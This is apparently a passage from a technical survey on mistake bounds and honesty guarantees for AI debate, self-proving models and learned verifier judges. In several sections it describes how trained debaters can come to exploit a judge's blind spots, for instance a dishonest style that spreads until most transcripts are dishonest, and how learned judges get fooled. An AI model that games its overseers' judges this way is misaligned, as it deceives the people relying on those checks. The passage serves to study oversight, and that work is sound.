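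In each of T rounds, the adversary poses a question with two possible answers, and the players debate it once. They see the verdict, which names one of the answers, but never learn which answer is correct. They know a class of possible judges that includes the real one.

For every judge in the class and every question, there must be exactly one answer that a proposer can defend against all possible replies, and that answer counts as correct. This condition assumes what Irving and colleagues hoped, that the best strategy is an honest one. Players who knew the judge would therefore never make a mistake, so every mistake in the theory comes from not yet knowing the judge.

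### A lease with four clauses

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each round. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that a single number, the Littlestone dimension, determines the best possible mistake bound in this setting. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) defines it using trees of yes-or-no questions, in which each answer determines the next question. A class of rules shatters a tree if every route from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. An adversary can force that many mistakes on any deterministic learner by following the tree and declaring each prediction wrong, and the best deterministic learner never makes more.

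Debaters need a different tree because they learn only the verdict. Suppose the question in every round is whether a tenant may end a certain lease early. The lease has four clauses, and each player cites one. The judge recognises at most one clause as a break clause, and the players don't know which, if any. The judge says yes if either player cites that clause, and no otherwise. The class therefore contains five judges, one for each clause and one who always says no. If the real judge recognises clause 3 as the break clause, the correct answer is yes, because a proposer can cite it and no reply will change the verdict.

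A debate tree is a complete plan for the adversary. Each node holds a question, and each branch leaving it is an answer and a full transcript that the players might produce. The lease question has 2 possible answers and 16 possible transcripts, so its node has 32 branches. For each branch, the plan specifies the verdict and the next question. The only restriction is that, for every route through the tree, at least one judge in the class would have given all the verdicts along it.

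To score a route, take each judge who fits its verdicts, count the rounds in which the proposer's answer differs from the one that is correct under that judge, and keep the largest count. The largest count is the right one because the adversary can wait until the end to decide which of the remaining judges was real. The players choose the route, so the depth of a tree is the lowest score of any route through it. The debate learning dimension, d, is the greatest depth that any tree achieves:

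d = max over trees, min over routes, max over fitting judges, of the number of mistakes.

In the lease example, one tree ends after a single round with the verdict "no" on every branch. At least two clauses are still untested at that point, and the judge who always says no is still possible. That judge makes the proposer's answer a mistake if it was yes, and a judge who recognises one of the untested clauses makes it a mistake if it was no. Every route scores 1, so the dimension is at least 1.

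It is also at most 1, because the players can test all four clauses in two rounds. In the first round the proposer answers yes and the players cite clauses 1 and 2. In the second it answers no and they cite clauses 3 and 4. Exactly one of the two answers is wrong, and the two verdicts together show which. The proposer changes its answer because answering yes both times would risk two mistakes, since a "no" verdict in the first round doesn't reveal whether the first answer was wrong. The players have to count mistakes separately for each judge who might be the real one, and hedge between those judges.

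Lechner and colleagues use larger versions of this example in one of their proofs. With 200 clauses, the same strategy takes 100 rounds and makes 50 mistakes, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer. If the judge says no for 99 rounds, at least two clauses remain untested, so both answers are still possible. One of those answers must have been wrong at least 50 times. The class has 201 judges and its dimension is 50.

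Players who saw the correct answer after the first round would make at most one mistake. More generally, an ordinary online learner choosing among K rules can limit itself to log₂ K mistakes by following the majority of the remaining rules, since each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. For 201 rules, that is at most 7 mistakes. Debaters aren't guaranteed this logarithmic dependence on K, which also kept the union bound small for finite classes. In the lease example, each "no" eliminates only two judges.

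Lechner and colleagues' main theorem is that d is exactly the best mistake bound for cooperating debaters who play deterministically. Cooperating debaters act as a single learner and choose the whole transcript for what the verdict will reveal, instead of each trying to win. No such pair can guarantee fewer than d mistakes, because the adversary can follow the deepest tree. To guarantee at most d, the players work out the worst total of past and future mistakes that could result from each possible answer and transcript, then pick the answer and transcript with the lowest total. This worst total is at most d at the start, and the proof shows that it never rises.

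The tree construction comes from *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025), which studies a teacher who responds to a wrong answer by naming a feature that distinguishes the new example from an earlier one. In that setting the learner is told when it has made a mistake, so it doesn't need the separate tallies.

### When the players compete

Debate training normally rewards each player for beating the other. Let the players' losses be L_P, the number of rounds in which the judge rejects the proposer's answer, and L_O, the number in which the judge accepts it. These losses add up to T, the total number of rounds.

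A proposer who knew how the judge decides could avoid every loss, but an opponent with the same knowledge could not. A round is irrefutable if the proposer gives the correct answer and argues so well that no reply would change the verdict. If there are U such rounds, even a perfect opponent loses U times. Lechner and colleagues therefore judge the opponent by its regret, L_O − U, the number of rounds it lost but could have won. The proposer's regret is its number of losses, L_P.

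The number of mistakes, M, is at most the sum of the two regrets. The proof takes three lines. The proposer's answer is correct in every irrefutable round, so M ≤ T − U. Exactly one player loses each round, so T = L_P + L_O. Therefore

M ≤ L_P + (L_O − U).

This resembles the earlier inequality 1 − H ≤ R + F. The first term counts the rejections, and the second covers the false acceptances, since no false answer is irrefutable and so the opponent could have defeated each one. If the judge satisfies the condition on the class, any bound on the opponent's regret also bounds the false acceptances. This regret can't be computed from the verdicts alone, because U depends on how the judge would have responded to replies that nobody made.

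Regret and loss lead to very different results in an example with four judges. The players debate the same yes-or-no question every round, and the proposer has two arguments, one strong and one weak. The judge gives the correct answer whatever the opponent says if the proposer uses the strong argument, but adopts the answer the opponent endorses if the proposer uses the weak one. The players don't know the correct answer or which argument is strong, so there are four possible judges.

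The best proposer picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random, keeps it while it wins, and discards it for another when it loses. It discards at most three combinations, and at most 1.5 on average, before finding the right one.

The opponent's best strategy is harder to define. Every opponent loses all T rounds against a proposer who plays irrefutably, so all opponents have the same worst-case loss. By this standard, an opponent that always endorses the proposer's answer is optimal. But with probability ¼, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. The opponent then agrees, the judge accepts, and the proposer has no reason to change, so it gives the wrong answer in all T rounds. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least T/4, and closer to T/3 if we include the cases where the proposer reaches this combination second.

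The verdicts from such a run would look excellent because the judge rejects at most one answer across 10,000 debates, but there is a one-in-three chance that every accepted answer is false.

An opponent that minimises regret always endorses the other answer. It wins whenever the proposer uses the weak argument and loses only when the proposer can't be refuted, so its regret is zero. The proposer then loses with every combination except the right one. Its expected number of losses is 1.5, so its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5. The exact expected number of mistakes is 1, because one of the three losing combinations pairs the correct answer with a weak argument, which counts as a loss but not a mistake.

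Lechner and colleagues conclude that competing debaters should minimise regret instead of loss. In practice the difference may be smaller than the example suggests. For any given series of moves by the proposer, U is fixed, so an opponent that reduces its losses reduces its regret by the same amount. An opponent trained to win against the proposer it faces would soon learn to contradict weak arguments. The problem in the example comes from using worst-case loss as the standard, which gives the opponent no reason to try.

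Minimising worst-case regret can also fail. In the second example, one special question has an unknown answer, and the judge always answers it correctly, whatever the players say. The players know that the answer to every other question is no. But on each of those questions, only one of the proposer's two arguments withstands a good reply, and the players don't know which.

Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because the first verdict on the special question reveals its answer. A competing proposer does worst when every question is new and ordinary, because it then guesses the right argument only half the time. Its worst-case regret is therefore T/2, and no strategy can do better. A proposer that guesses at random on the special question and never learns from the verdicts has the same worst-case regret, so it also counts as optimal. This proposer is wrong in half of all rounds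 if the adversary asks only the special question.

The example proves that optimal worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning, but not that competition prevents it, although Lechner and colleagues present the result as a gap between competition and cooperation. A competing proposer that remembered the answer to the special question would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake.

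They suggest that training debaters to cooperate may be a promising and neglected approach, but it is unclear what reward this training would use. The developer can't reward the debaters for avoiding mistakes, because nobody sees the mistakes. If the debaters were rewarded whenever the judge accepts an answer, they would learn to persuade the judge together. The optimal cooperating learner avoids this problem only because it reasons explicitly about every judge in the class.

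### From a mistake bound to an honesty rate

A mistake bound limits the number of wrong answers during training. A guarantee for new questions requires a further step, online-to-batch conversion, which Lechner and colleagues do not take. Hsu (2017), in *Batch learning via online prediction*, gives a short proof and credits the idea to Helmbold and Warmuth (1995).

Assume now that the questions are independent draws from D instead of an adversary's choices, and that we save the debaters before every round. Let f_t be the rule by which the version saved before round t answers questions. After T rounds, we pick one of the T saved versions at random and use it from then on. Its probability of answering a new question x incorrectly is

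(1/T) · Σ P( f_t(x) is wrong ).

The rule f_t depends only on the first t − 1 rounds, so the question x_t is just as new to it as x, and comes from the same distribution. We can therefore replace x with x_t in each term. The sum then becomes the expected number of mistakes during training, which is at most d, and so

expected dishonesty rate on new questions ≤ d / T.

The dimension was 50 for the lease with 200 clauses. A richer class with the same dimension and many different questions would have the same mistake bound, so after 10,000 debates on independent questions, the expected dishonesty rate would be at most 50/10,000, or 0.5%. Lowering this upper bound to 0.1% would take 50,000 debates.

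The proof doesn't require anyone to observe a mistake, so it suits debate, where mistakes are invisible. It also bounds the honesty rate H directly, because the condition on the judge replaces a separate term for false acceptances.

The 0.5% is an average over possible training runs and choices of version. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the chosen version is dishonest on 10% or more of new questions is at most 5%. Hsu also proves a high-confidence bound for a system that picks a saved version at random for every question. With 95% confidence, the system's error rate is at most the share of mistakes during training plus Hoeffding's margin for T rounds, which here is 0.5% plus 1.2 points, or 1.7%. An ordinary learner can count its training mistakes to get this bound without a held-out test. Debaters can't count their mistakes, so the bound here uses the theorem's limit of 50.

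Neither guarantee covers the final version, which a developer would normally deploy. A learner that makes 50 mistakes could in principle make them late, so its last version might be worse than its average one. A majority vote of all the saved versions is a single fixed rule with at most twice the average error, here 1%, but it requires running 10,000 versions on each question.

The same conversion works for competing players. Their expected dishonesty rate is at most the sum of their worst-case regrets divided by T.

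### A few misjudged rounds

So far the judge has always given the verdict that the players' arguments deserve. Lechner and colleagues next allow the judge to give the opposite verdict in up to k rounds.

In the lease example, suppose there are 4d clauses and the adversary reverses the first k verdicts that should have been yes. The players then have to cite the break clause k + 1 times to reveal it, instead of once. They don't know which clause it is, so they have to cite every clause that often, and they can cite only two per round. Until they have cited the break clause that often, the verdict is always no, and if the lease has a break clause with probability ½, any answer is wrong about half the time. Any strategy makes at least kd − ¼ mistakes in expectation over the first 4kd rounds. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is almost 1,000 mistakes in 4,000 rounds.

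Half of these mistakes happen when the lease has no break clause and the judge has made no errors. The players still have to consider that the judge might have missed something.

For any class of dimension d, Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy with at most 16kd expected mistakes. It runs 4k copies of the optimal cooperating learner. In each round, the proposer gives the copies' majority answer, and one randomly picked copy chooses the transcript and receives the verdict. At most k copies ever receive a wrong verdict, so at least 3k never do. If the majority answer is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, including at least k that never receive a wrong verdict. The randomly picked copy is one of these with probability at least ¼.

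Each copy makes at most d mistakes in the rounds where it is clean and receives the verdict, so the copies make at most 4kd such mistakes in total. The majority's expected number of mistakes is at most four times that, or 16kd. The players need to know k in advance to choose the number of copies.

In ordinary online learning, wrong labels are much less harmful. If the best rule in a class of Littlestone dimension d disagrees with k of the labels, Filmus and colleagues prove that the best randomised learner makes k + Θ(√(kd) + d) mistakes, counted against the labels it sees, where Θ omits constant factors. The error rate therefore approaches the share of wrong labels as the rounds go on. The table compares the results for 10,000 rounds and dimension 10, with the constants set to 1.

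| Misjudged rounds | Ordinary online learning | Debate, clause example | Debate, guarantee for any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 14 mistakes | at least about 10 | at most 160 |
| 10 | about 30 | at least about 100 | at most 1,600 |
| 100 | about 142 | at least about 1,000 | at most 16,000 |

If the judge errs in 100 of 10,000 rounds (1%), the guarantee for debate allows 16,000 mistakes, which is more than the number of rounds, so it is uninformative. At dimension 10, the guarantee is informative only if the judge errs in fewer than 1 round in 160. At dimension 50, the limit is 1 in 800, and a single misjudged round in 10,000 raises the upper bound on the dishonesty rate from 0.5% to 8%.

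A better proof might reduce the factor of 16, but not the factor of d. In the clause example, misjudging 1% of rounds causes a dishonesty rate of at least about 10%, whatever the players do, because the useful information in debate can be concentrated in a few verdicts. An ordinary learner sees a label in every round that counts for or against each rule, so it eventually identifies the true rule despite k wrong labels. But when only one clause in 40 matters, an adversary who controls 100 verdicts can hide it for thousands of rounds.

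### Games in which the payoffs are fixed

Two earlier papers also analyse debate as a repeated game, but their players don't have to learn how the judge decides. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each player N possible actions, such as all sentences of a certain length, and a fixed payoff for every pair of actions. This corresponds to repeating a debate on one question before one judge. The game is difficult because N is too large for the players to list their actions.

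This analysis assumes access to an oracle that finds a player's best action against everything the other player has done so far. A language model asked for its best reply might play this role. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action. Any efficient algorithm that relies on exact best replies can still have regret that grows with √N, where N is the number of actions. If the oracle adds random noise to each action's total payoff before choosing the highest, regret over T rounds falls to about √(T·ln N). When both players of a zero-sum game keep their regret low, their average play approaches equilibrium.

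For sentences of 1,000 bits, ln N is 693. Ignoring constants, the players need about 277,000 rounds of the same game to reduce average regret to 0.05.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps actual language models. Two copies of GPT-3.5 debated 100 reading-comprehension questions before a third copy, which could not see the passage. The debaters received feedback from the judge between rounds but no training. The judge chose the correct answer more often when the debaters both sampled their words at random and saw a noisy version of the judge's probabilities. This was the only one of three ways of adding noise that gave a significant improvement (p = 0.045, one-tailed), and the evidence is weak because there were so few questions.

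*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) adds the assumption that a small unknown set of r actions earn a higher reward than the rest, whatever the other player does. Its algorithm keeps a list of good actions and extends it with best replies, which must belong to the hidden set because nothing outside it earns as much. This limits swap regret to about √(T·r³·ln r). Swap regret is a stricter measure that also counts what a player could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. When all players have low swap regret, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from its recommended action.

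The bound doesn't depend on N, but it grows quickly with r. Ignoring constants, it guarantees average swap regret of at most 0.05 after about 920,000 rounds when r = 10, but when r = 1,000 it is vacuous until nearly 7 billion rounds. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest the set of grammatical sentences as an example of the hidden set, but that set is far too large for the bound to be useful.

The oracles in both papers need the payoff table, so they start with information that Lechner and colleagues' debaters have to discover. Neither paper measures whether the answer favoured at equilibrium is true. Their results could help show that training reaches an approximate equilibrium on the training questions, which is one part of a guarantee, but they don't address new questions.

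### Applying the theory to trained debaters

Nobody has calculated the debate learning dimension for neural network judges, and results from ordinary online learning suggest that it could be very large or infinite. If the judge gives the correct answer whatever the players say, the players see the correct answer every round, so debate learning becomes ordinary online learning. The debate learning dimension then equals the Littlestone dimension, which can be infinite even for simple classes.

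For example, suppose the correct answer is yes when a score between 0 and 1 exceeds an unknown cut-off. This class has VC dimension 1, but as *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) notes, its Littlestone dimension is infinite. The adversary can keep asking about scores in the range where the cut-off might still lie, and declare the learner's answer wrong every time. Independent questions rarely land in this range as it shrinks, so the class is easy to learn from them even though its mistake bound is infinite.

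Neural networks behave similarly. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks whose units output only a sign. It proves a finite mistake bound when every unit in the first hidden layer separates all inputs by some minimum margin, but for some of these networks the number of mistakes is exponential in the number of input coordinates. Requiring a margin in every layer removes this dependence, but the bound then grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) gives positive results for several kinds of single-layer network, but shows that no learner can guarantee finite error for networks with two or more layers, even those with only a few units.

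For a judge with 4 billion 16-bit weights, the log₂ K bound is 64 billion mistakes. If the judge differs from a known model by an 80-bit update, an ordinary learner would make at most 80 mistakes. The lease example shows that debaters may not get even these logarithmic bounds, so a useful theorem would have to identify judges whose verdicts reveal a lot about the judge.

The optimal cooperating learner is also far too slow to run, because it has to consider every judge that fits the record, every transcript, and every way the adversary might continue. Even in the earlier six-turn debate, with 64 transcripts and two possible answers, looking just three rounds ahead means checking about 2 million sequences of moves, and real arguments have many more options. Language models are trained by gradient descent instead, and no theorem shows that it keeps the number of mistakes close to d. The 0.5%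 guarantee in the example above therefore applies only to the optimal learner, not to any debater trained so far.

The results on misjudged rounds mostly assume an adversary who times the errors to do the most damage. Random errors can be much less harmful. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, all questions share one correct answer, and each has four possible pairs of arguments, one of which leads to the wrong verdict. If the players pick arguments at random, three quarters of the verdicts are correct on average. A learner that answers with the majority of past verdicts then makes at most about 8.5 mistakes in expectation, however many rounds there are.

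Suppose that in a random third of rounds the verdict is wrong whatever the players argue. The share of correct verdicts drops to two thirds of three quarters, or one half, so the verdicts are coin flips and every strategy is wrong half the time. If this happens in only 1% of rounds, 74% of verdicts are still correct, and the same calculation limits the expected number of mistakes to about 9. Random errors at this rate have almost no effect on these players, although adversarial errors at the same rate made the general guarantee empty.

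Ordinary online learning has a general theorem of this kind. *Robust Online Classification* (2023) considers labels with random noise and counts the learner's mistakes against the true labels. The number of mistakes can stay below a fixed limit even as wrong labels keep accumulating. A similar theorem for debate would support Buhl and colleagues' expectation that a judge's random errors average out over training, but it wouldn't cover systematic errors.

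## Theorems for learned provers and learned judges

A mistake bound limits the total number of wrong answers, but a user of the finished system wants to know whether a particular answer is correct. Work on proof systems offers a guarantee for each answer, provided that a judge of proven reliability checks it. If the judge is a model trained on a limited number of human verdicts, the guarantee also depends on how well the judge generalizes.

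### A prover that learns to convince a fixed judge

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models that answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed program that acts as the judge. The program questions the model for a set number of rounds, with no opponent, and then accepts or rejects the answer. Before training, someone has to prove two facts about the program. Completeness means an honest prover can always get the correct answer accepted. Soundness, as before, means the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. Here that bound must hold on every question and against every prover, even one with unlimited computing power and access to the judge's code.

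For example, a model might claim that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and give the numbers 1 and −1 as proof. The judge checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides 53, so none can be larger. A wrong answer always fails one of the checks, whatever numbers the model gives with it, so s = 0.

A model's verifiability is the probability, 1 − R, that the judge accepts its answer to a question from D. A model with verifiability β is correct with probability at least β − s, because the rate F of accepted false answers can't exceed s. A held-out test or a compression bound can establish β.

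Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. Transcript learning trains the model to reproduce an honest prover's side of recorded exchanges that ended in acceptance. If finding proofs is too slow, one can sometimes choose a solution first and build a question around it, but the resulting questions may differ from those that users ask. Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback has the model generate its own exchanges with the judge and reinforces the accepted ones. This needs no recordings, but the model must already get some answers accepted before training. Zhu and colleagues computed compression bounds for training with verifiable rewards, which is a later version of this method.

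Only transcript learning has a convergence theorem. Its central quantity is the agreement, the probability that the model reproduces the prover's side of a recorded transcript on a question from D. Agreement can't exceed verifiability, because the judge accepts every recorded transcript. Suppose that

- the agreement is a concave function of the parameters θ,
- some θ of length less than B has agreement at least 1 − ε/2,
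- the gradient of the log-probability of any token has length at most G, and
- a proof has at most C tokens.

Then training on N ≥ 4C²B²G²/ε² fresh transcripts produces a model whose expected verifiability is at least 1 − ε. Each transcript concerns a new question, so the theorem already covers new questions and needs no separate generalization gap. With C = 10, B = 10 and G = 1, guaranteeing an expected verifiability of 90% takes 4 million transcripts, and 95% takes 16 million.

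The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, but the concavity assumption is very strong. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for deep networks in general. Taken literally, it fails for every model that can learn anything, because a nonconstant concave function on an unbounded space eventually falls below zero, which a probability can't do. The proof still works if the agreement is concave within a ball of radius B and training keeps θ inside it, but nobody has shown that both conditions hold for a language model.

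In the experiments, a transformer with 6.3 million parameters learned to compute greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000 and to prove its answers. Amit and colleagues tested it on 1,000 held-out pairs. The last two columns follow from the published figures and s = 0.

| Training | Correct | Accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% | 0% |
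| Transcript learning, then judge's feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Transcript learning with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% | 0% |

All three models knew nearly all the answers, so the difference comes from how well they learned to prove them. The worked steps are intermediate results of Euclid's algorithm. The model writes them before its proof, and the judge never sees them. A training run with these steps took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, while the run with the judge's feedback took more than a month.

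### Checking each answer at the time of use

Amit and colleagues recommend running the judge on every answer a user intends to rely on. Soundness holds for each question separately, whether or not it resembles the training questions. If the model generalizes badly, the judge rejects more of its answers and the user more often gets no answer, but the probability of receiving a false answer with the judge's approval stays at or below s.

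This is a stronger guarantee than any bound on an average, but it doesn't mean that nearly all accepted answers are correct. If s is 1% and the model is wrong on every question of some kind, the judge may accept one in a hundred of its answers to those questions, and all the accepted answers will be false. Retrying also weakens the guarantee. If a user asks for a new answer after each rejection, up to 20 times, the judge could accept a false one with probability 18%. Repeating the check on the same answer strengthens the guarantee. If three runs with fresh randomness must all accept, the limit falls from 1% to one in a million.

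The method requires a proof and a run of the judge for every answer, and it loses correct answers that the model can't prove. Running the judge takes little compute for arithmetic, but a person who spent a minute judging each of 10,000 answers would need about 167 hours. Someone must also design a sound judge for each task, and the method currently trains a separate model for each task.

Debate could use the same arrangement, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, but its judge relies on a learned opponent. If that opponent generalizes badly, the judge will again accept falsehoods. A sound program doesn't depend on a learned opponent because it chooses its own queries.

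A human judge also makes mistakes in carrying out the checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove soundness for human reviewers if the task supplies limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Suppose a correctly performed check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person overlooks 10% of exposed flaws and reports a flaw in a true claim 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, a false claim survives five checks with probability 5%, and a true one with probability 77%. More checks reject more false claims but also more true ones, and with ten checks the probabilities fall to 0.25% and 60%.

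The limits must also hold after any dialogue the prover might have steered. For a conference schedule, picking a requirement at random gives a conflict a known chance of coming up, and the person only has to compare two entries. Nobody has a comparable limit on how often a person misjudges a long argument from a prover trained to win.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

People can't judge every training debate, so developers may train a model on a limited number of human verdicts and let it judge the rest. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask how many labelled proofs it takes to train such a judge. Their judge reads a proof step by step and decides whether each step follows from what came before. Each label marks the whole proof as correct or identifies its first faulty step.

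Suppose that training chooses among J possible judges, one of which is always right, and that the proofs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Training picks any judge that agrees with every label. A judge that errs on at least a fraction ε of proofs agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so by the union bound

m = (ln J + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labelled proofs are enough to rule out all such judges with probability at least 1 − δ. The denominator is ε instead of the 2ε² in Hoeffding's bound because the chosen judge makes no training errors. For a judge that differs from a known model by an 80-bit update, about 5,800 proofs guarantee an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For an infinite class of VC dimension d, the number is proportional to (d·ln T + ln(1/δ))/ε, where T is the largest number of steps in a proof.

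The theorem assumes that the labels are perfect and that the class of judges contains a perfect one. Neither assumption holds when the labels are human verdicts on debates. The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution of proofs, and this assumption fails when a model uses the judge's verdicts to revise its proofs. Balcan and colleagues describe a model that learns which step the judge rejected, replaces it, and tries again until the judge accepts. The revised proofs no longer come from the distribution on which the judge was tested.

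### How training changes the transcripts

Training debaters against a judge has the same effect on a larger scale, because it makes winning transcripts more common, including those that won because the judge made a mistake. Suppose that at first half of the proposer's transcripts are honest, and the judge accepts 95% of them. The other half are dishonest and come in 100 equally common styles. The judge always rejects 99 of these styles and always accepts the other one. Its error rate on these transcripts is only 3%, with 2.5 points from rejected honest transcripts and 0.5 points from accepted dishonest ones.

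Now suppose that each round of training keeps the accepted transcripts and teaches the proposer to imitate them. The 99 rejected styles disappear after one round. The accepted dishonest style starts out a hundredth as common as honest transcripts, but the ratio of dishonest to honest transcripts grows by a factor of 1/0.95 each round, because the judge rejects 5% of the honest ones. After 90 rounds the two are equally common. After 180 rounds, 99% of transcripts are dishonest, and the judge accepts all of the dishonest ones. The judge hasn't changed, and its error rate on the original transcripts is still 3%.

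Training the opponent also shifts the transcripts. The opponent will repeat any objection that makes the judge reject honest answers, which gives the proposer even less reason to be honest. Collecting more verdicts on debates from the start of training wouldn't help, since only one in 200 of those transcripts used the dishonest style. The judge needs either a guarantee that covers transcripts it has never seen or new verdicts on the transcripts that training produces.

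### Judges that must reject every false proof

Balcan and colleagues call a judge trustable if, on most questions from D, it accepts no faulty proof. The questions must come from D, but the proofs can come from any source, including a prover trained against the judge.

This takes few questions when each has only a few correct proofs and the learner sees all of them. The correct proofs for a question form a tree of permitted steps. A faulty proof has to leave the tree, so the learner adds every possible first departure as a negative example. A judge that labels all of a question's examples correctly can't accept any faulty proof of it. The formula for m then applies unchanged, with questions in place of labelled proofs. A question with one correct proof of 10 steps and 1,000 possible steps at each point produces about 10,000 examples, but a program can generate them without human help.

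The judge also rejects valid proofs that are missing from the tree, and most debate questions can be argued correctly in very many ways. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider a learner that sees one randomly chosen correct proof per question. It accepts a new proof only when every judge consistent with the examples would accept it. This learner never accepts a faulty proof, but the number of examples in its guarantee grows in proportion to J instead of ln J.

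For some classes of judges, no learner can avoid this growth. Suppose all possible proofs for a single question are divided into J groups, and judge i rejects only the proofs in group i. One group, chosen at random, is faulty. Each correct proof in the sample shows only that its own group is not faulty, so after J/4 examples at least three quarters of the groups remain unseen. A learned judge that accepts at least half of the correct proofs must accept some from at least J/4 unseen groups, which is at least a third of them. It therefore accepts a faulty proof with probability at least one third. For the 2^80 judges that 80-bit updates can produce, J/4 is about 3 × 10^23.

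This is a worst case, and some large classes are much easier. Suppose proofs may cite any of 80 axioms, an unknown subset of which is valid, and the class has one judge for each subset, which accepts the proofs that cite only axioms in that subset. There are again 2^80 judges, but the learner can accept only proofs whose axioms have all appeared in correct proofs, and the number of examples it needs is proportional to the number of axioms. This class is easy because, for any two judges, some judge in the class accepts exactly the steps they both accept. Nothing suggests that neural network judges have this property.

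### Why the judge must see the results of its own mistakes

In the example with J groups, seeing one faulty proof would have settled the matter. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that learn this way, online and from their own errors. The judge learns the truth after each verdict, and the theory counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. A judge that must never accept a faulty step can be forced into J − 1 wrong rejections. For a million judges, the limit falls from 999,999 mistakes with no wrong acceptances allowed to at most 1,413 in total with one allowed, and at most 181 with two.

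These limits hold for any sequence of proofs, including one produced by debaters who adapt to the judge. But if a person has to check every verdict, the learned judge saves no labour. *Verify to Amplify* therefore converts the mistake bound into a guarantee for new questions. A generator proposes one step at a time, and the judge accepts the step or asks for another. A person labels these exchanges on a sample of questions, and the learner updates the judge after each mistake. The learner then tests the saved versions of the judge on fresh questions and keeps one that does well.

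Even a weak generator becomes useful with such a judge. A generator that finds a correct next step only 20% of the time completes a ten-step proof unaided about once in ten million attempts. With up to 27 tries per step and an error-free judge, it would succeed at least 95% of the time. When the judge makes errors, the combined system outputs either a proof or "I don't know". If the judge's mistake bounds are 1 wrong acceptance and 99 wrong rejections, and the total error allowance is 10%, the system gives an incorrect proof on at most 0.1% of new questions, and the judge's errors add at most 10 percentage points to the rate of "I don't know". This requires about 8,000 training questions, with up to 270 labels on each, and further questions to test the saved judges.

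*Verify to Amplify* proves that training the judge on old records in which a person gave all the verdicts can fail, although it would take less effort. The proof uses a generator that draws its steps from two pools. The small pool has n steps, a fixed share of them faulty, and the generator rarely draws from it. The large pool is enormous and contains a single faulty step. After the judge wrongly rejects a correct step, the generator proposes the large pool's faulty step half the time.

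The person in the records never wrongly rejects a step, so the records don't show how the generator reacts to such a mistake. They also almost certainly omit the hidden faulty step and most of the small pool. A judge trained on them must guess about unseen steps. If it rejects most unseen steps from the enormous pool, it constantly rejects correct work. If it accepts them, it will probably accept the hidden step too. In that case, accepting unseen steps from the small pool lets faulty ones through, and rejecting them turns away correct ones, which prompts the generator to propose the hidden step.

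With m recorded interactions, the rate of wrong acceptances is therefore at least proportional to n/m, unless the judge wrongly rejects correct steps at a constant rate. Interactive training achieves a wrong-acceptance rate of about 1/m, ignoring logarithms, and a wrong-rejection rate of about n/m. The constants in the lower bound are small, so the bound is more useful for showing how errors grow with n than for predicting error rates.

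A proposer in a debate could behave like this generator. When the judge rejects a sound argument, the proposer may try one that appears in no recorded debate, so the judge has not been trained on it. People should therefore label debates held in front of the current learned judge, and keep doing so as the judge changes. The theorem for new questions also assumes that the generator carries nothing over from one question to the next. It may react to verdicts within a question, but its parameters are fixed, whereas debate training keeps changing the debaters' parameters. *Verify to Amplify* leaves noisy human labels to future work, but a few misjudged rounds were enough to severely weaken the guarantees for debaters.

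Developers also cannot assume that training a judge to equilibrium with the prover makes the judge sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) proves this for a game in which the prover sends one message and the judge then decides. For some problems that have a sound and complete way of judging, equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a prover and judge to achieve it. The paper also distinguishes a judge's average error from its worst error on any question. A judge with a low average error may still be easy to fool on particular questions.

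### The extra term for a learned judge

Let R and R̂ now be rejection rates under the learned judge. Write F_p for the probability that the proposer answers dishonestly and a person who read the debate would accept the answer. Write E for the probability that the learned judge accepts an answer that the person would reject. Every dishonest answer that the learned judge accepts falls into one of these two cases, so the inequality for the dishonesty rate gains a term:

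1 − H ≤ R̂ + (R − R̂) + F_p + E.

E concerns debates on new questions between the players after training. In the example of the 100 styles, training raised E from 0.5% to 99% if a person would have rejected the dishonest style. A trustable judge would limit E whatever the debaters had learned, but only under the strong conditions of those theorems.

Measuring E, unlike measuring F_p, doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If a person rereads 300 randomly chosen debates between the finished players on new questions and never rejects an answer that the learned judge accepted, then E is at most 1% with 95% confidence. However, those 300 verdicts also give the person's rejection rate, which can't exceed R + E. Adding F_p to that rate therefore gives a bound on dishonesty that is at least as tight, without using the learned judge.

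So a learned judge saves human labour during training but not in certifying the result. It can also save labour afterwards, by checking every answer before a user sees it. The rate of false answers that reach users is then at most F_p + E, however badly the proposer generalizes. However, both terms still depend on how the proposer and opponent behave on users' questions.

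## When new questions come from a different distribution

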